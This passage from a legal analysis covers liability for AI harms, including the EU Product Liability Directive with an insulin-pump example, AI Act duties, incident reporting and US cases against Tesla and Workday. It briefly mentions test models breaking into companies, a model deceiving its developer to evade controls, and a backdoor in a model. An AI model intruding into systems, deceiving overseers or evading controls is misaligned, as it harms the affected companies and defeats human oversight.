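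To decide what a firm should have known, we need to ask why it didn't know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company might not know about a risk in a system it uses. A supplier may have kept the information confidential, the supplier may not have known either, or the risk may come from interactions between different suppliers' technologies and appear only once the company starts using the system. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, an employer that never compared men's and women's interview rates has a poor excuse if it needed only its own records to do so. The ranking model's supplier has a better excuse if it asked customers about their parsers and cut-offs and they refused to answer.

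## What the law does when the trace is incomplete

A court has to decide a claim even if nobody finds out which step caused the harm. If injured people had to prove the whole history of an AI system, most of them would lose. Legislators have therefore made some claims easier to prove. They have also required companies to keep records and report incidents, whether or not anyone sues.

### An overdose with three possible origins

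The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. As first published, it covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules covered those from before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

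Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an insulin pump in 2027. A model inside the pump reads her blood sugar and sets the dose. One night she receives too much insulin, has a seizure and spends a week in hospital. The company that sells the pump bought the model from a software firm, which trained it on patient records from a data company. The records may have been wrong, the software firm may have trained the model badly, or the pump company may have connected the model to the sensor incorrectly. An expert who has seen only the pump estimates the chance of each as follows.

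| Possible origin | Probability | What was defective |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training data | 30% | The model, and therefore the pump |
| Poor training of the model | 25% | The model, and therefore the pump |
| Faulty integration | 25% | The pump only |
| Something else, such as an injection she forgot | 20% | Nothing |

No single origin is more likely than not, so she would probably lose if she had to prove which one was responsible. But the Directive requires her to prove only that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The expert's estimates for the three possible origins add up to an 80% chance that the pump was defective.

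### Whom she can sue

The pump company is liable for any defect in the pump, including a defect in a component it built in. The software firm is also liable if a defect in its model made the pump defective. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) confirms in its recitals that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

The data company is harder to hold liable, because information is not a product under the recitals. This probably matters little to the injured woman. Faulty records make the model trained on them defective, so she can claim from the software firm or the pump company instead.

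If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue the company that stored and dispatched the product. When no liable company in the EU can be identified, a shop that sold the pump becomes liable unless, within a month of her request, it names such a company or its own supplier. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too.

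### Getting the evidence

Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. For example, it could have to summarize millions of lines of dosing logs in a table that a judge can follow.

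These disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the case. If she sues only the pump company, she may not get the software firm's training records, unless national law offers another route. So she has a reason to sue both firms, even though either could pay her in full. Disclosure also cannot recover logs that a company has deleted.

### What the court can presume

The Directive allows a court to presume a defect, or the link between a defect and the damage, in five situations.

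| What has to be established | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The pump company withholds its dosing logs |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The pump cannot keep a log that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The pump delivers ten times the dose it displays |
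| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | Causal link | A pump that gives too much insulin, and a seizure from low blood sugar |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Proof would require explaining how the model works inside |

If the pump's memory shows a tenfold overdose, she may not need an expert on machine learning. The malfunction establishes the defect, and the seizure is a typical result of it. Her case is harder if many patients could have taken the dose safely, because then the pump did nothing obviously wrong.

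The rule on excessive difficulty is meant for such cases. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult. They add that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The claimant still has to show that a defect was likely. The Directive does not give a percentage, so courts will have to decide whether the expert's 80% is enough against the pump company and 55% against the software firm.

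The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. The pump company could replay the night's sensor readings through the same version of the software and show that it ordered a safe dose.

### Updates and learning after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a product was probably not defective when they put it on the market. Because software makers keep changing their products after that point, the Directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, updates, or a lack of updates needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has that control if it can still send updates.

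If an update in March caused the overdose, the pump company cannot defend itself by showing that the pump was safe in January. It also cannot defend itself by saying that the model taught itself the dangerous behaviour. The recitals state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. For injuries covered by the Directive, legislators have therefore assigned liability to the manufacturer, whereas Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines would leave nobody responsible.

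If a company releases a safer version of a product after an accident, that alone does not prove that the earlier version was defective. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to delay a repair for fear of a lawsuit.

### Paying first and dividing later

If both firms are liable, she can recover her whole loss from either. If the pump company pays her full loss of €200,000, it can then try to recover some of the money from the software firm under national law. The two firms may argue for years about the data, the model and the integration, but she does not have to wait for the result.

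The pump company still owes the patient the full €200,000 if a nurse also entered a wrong setting. Only the patient's own fault, or that of someone for whom she is responsible, can reduce the amount. Contracts cannot limit her rights, but they can affect who finally bears the cost. For example, a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek repayment from a very small software supplier.

She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. Her right usually expires ten years after the pump was placed on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

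### Different rules in different countries

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. A law firm's survey less than four months before the deadline found that three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

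The Directive also lets national laws differ on the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep the defence, including Germany, while Finland's draft omits it. If two separately harmless datasets had together created a backdoor in the pump's model before researchers knew this could happen, the German manufacturer might pay nothing, while a Finnish one would pay in full.

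Other differences may be harder to justify. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants, although Reed Smith notes that the Directive does not expressly let countries vary that threshold. Denmark's draft lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information. Finland's draft would rule out fines to enforce disclosure orders, so a claimant there might have to rely on the presumption that follows when a company refuses to comply.

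### Harms outside the Directive

The Directive does not help the applicant rejected by a biased hiring screen, because discrimination and purely financial losses do not create a claim by themselves. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of private data.

Only people can claim under the Directive, so the companies that Anthropic's test models broke into could not have used it either. The outcome is less certain for a person hurt by a prototype, because a developer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The developer might argue that a trial counts as neither.

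A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more kinds of harm. It dealt with fault-based claims against providers, developers or users for any damage that national law recognises. Under its "presumption of causality", as EUbusiness describes it, a victim would have had to show that someone had breached a relevant obligation and that a causal link with the AI system's performance was reasonably likely. For example, an applicant could have relied on the breach of a duty to check training data without proving exactly how the data changed their score.

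The European Commission proposed that directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake, while the centre-right Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. One Green member wanted a new law to cover testing and development too. Recent incidents with AI agents have made that question more pressing, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

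For now, a rejected applicant in Europe has to use other laws, including the EU's equality directives, its data protection law and the AI Act. Ljupcho Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, examines what evidence these laws can provide. Under the equality directives, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But an applicant who sees only a rejection letter may not have those facts.

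### Duties assigned before anything goes wrong

The AI Act assigns tasks to particular organisations in advance, so that an investigator can ask whether each did its job. It does not decide who compensates whom. The main duties concern high-risk systems such as hiring screens. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, providers must use representative data, document its sources, manage risks and have the system assessed before release. Deployers must arrange human oversight, monitor results and disclose their use of AI to applicants.

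A deployer can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could fall under the last of these. The chatbot's developer may never have intended or tested this use, so the Act places the duties on the organisation that chose the use. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one, unless it clearly ruled out its product being turned into a high-risk system.

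High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, much longer than the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues described. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which explains how they built the system, for ten years. Evidence of how a company designed a hiring screen will therefore often outlast evidence of what the screen did to a particular applicant.

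Rules for the largest general-purpose models go further by addressing responsibilities within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring severe risks, and for checking that the controls work. An investigator could use these assignments to learn which role was meant to control a risk, but not who made a particular change.

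The July 2026 postponement delayed the logging rules and other high-risk duties until December 2027 for hiring systems and August 2028 for medical devices, well after the liability rules start. Until August 2028, the woman with the pump can use a missing log to have a defect presumed only if another law, such as the rules on medical devices, required the log.

### Incident reports in Europe and California

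An authority that receives an incident report learns about a harm while the evidence may still exist. Sidhu and colleagues compare the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident with the one in SB 53, a California law for developers of the most advanced models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk |
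| Events without actual harm | Not covered | A model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and clearly increases catastrophic risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A hiring screen that broke discrimination law could trigger a report in Europe but not under California's SB 53, while a deceptive model that had not yet hurt anyone could trigger one in California but not in Europe. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

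The European rule requires a provider to report to the authorities once it has established a causal link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if the trace is incomplete. The first report may also be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This should help prevent urgent repairs from destroying evidence. Reporting does not, however, give an injured person a right to compensation.

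### A jury's percentages

US courts often ask a jury to divide fault by percentage. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

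In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensation at about $129 million. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that sum, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

Under the EU's rule, if a court found the car defective, McGee's fault would not reduce Tesla's liability to the victims, because he was a third party. They could claim full compensation from Tesla, which would then have to pursue McGee for his share. The jury's method is more precise about fault, but it leaves the victims to bear the loss if one party cannot pay.

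The jury's 33% figure is a judgement about how much each party was to blame. No experiment could have measured it, for the same reason that rerunning a pipeline could not show how to divide a joint effect between the two changes that produced it. The jurors could consider what McGee did and how Tesla had designed and described Autopilot without deciding which line of code or training example had mattered.

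### A vendor sued over employers' decisions

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns who can be a defendant. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers.

US discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software supplier. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants, Workday could be liable for how it did that task. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over across the country. The judge did not decide in either order whether the software discriminated.

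The agency theory lets applicants sue Workday, which may know more about the algorithm than any employer does. It does not settle whether Workday's model or an employer's settings caused a particular rejection. US employment law normally requires claimants to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. In race and sex claims, however, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could help applicants challenge a hiring system whose parser, ranking model and cut-off produce a disparity only in combination.

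### Whether presumptions are fair to companies

Companies worry that a presumption will make them pay for harm they did not cause. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and legal experts warned that inconsistent national laws could increase the risk of litigation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly argues that placing the full burden of regulatory duties on one party in a supply chain makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

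Courts will decide some claims wrongly under either approach. If 100 claims like the one about the pump each have a 60% chance of involving a defective product, about 40 will involve a sound one. When courts presume a defect and no company can rebut it, all 100 claimants receive compensation, including those 40. None of the claimants receive compensation if courts demand near-certainty, though a defective product injured about 60 of them.

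The European Parliament and Council defend the presumptions by arguing that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure. The claimant still has to prove part of the case, and a company with good records can rebut the rest. This defence is strong when the defendant built the model or holds its logs. The presumptions also give companies a reason to keep evidence, since a firm that deletes its records will find it harder to rebut them.

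The reply is weaker for a small pump company that licenses a model from a much larger firm. The company may be unable to see the training data or negotiate access to it, yet it is liable to the patient for the whole pump. It can seek repayment afterwards, but may need the same evidence it lacked at the trial. It is still better placed than the patient, because it chose the supplier, could test the assembled pump, and can insure itself or include the risk in its price.

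Sometimes nobody has the evidence. As Nautiyal's experiments showed, a developer can have every training record and still be unable to tell which examples taught a model a behaviour. The presumption then shifts the burden of proof to a company that cannot meet it, and the company may lose because nobody can establish the cause. This can be justified only if a business that profits from a product should bear its unexplained risks, a principle the Directive accepts by making liability independent of fault. That principle is a reasonable basis for deciding who pays for an injury, but a poor one for assigning blame. A judgment based on a presumption should not be read as a finding that the company's data, model or integration caused the harm.
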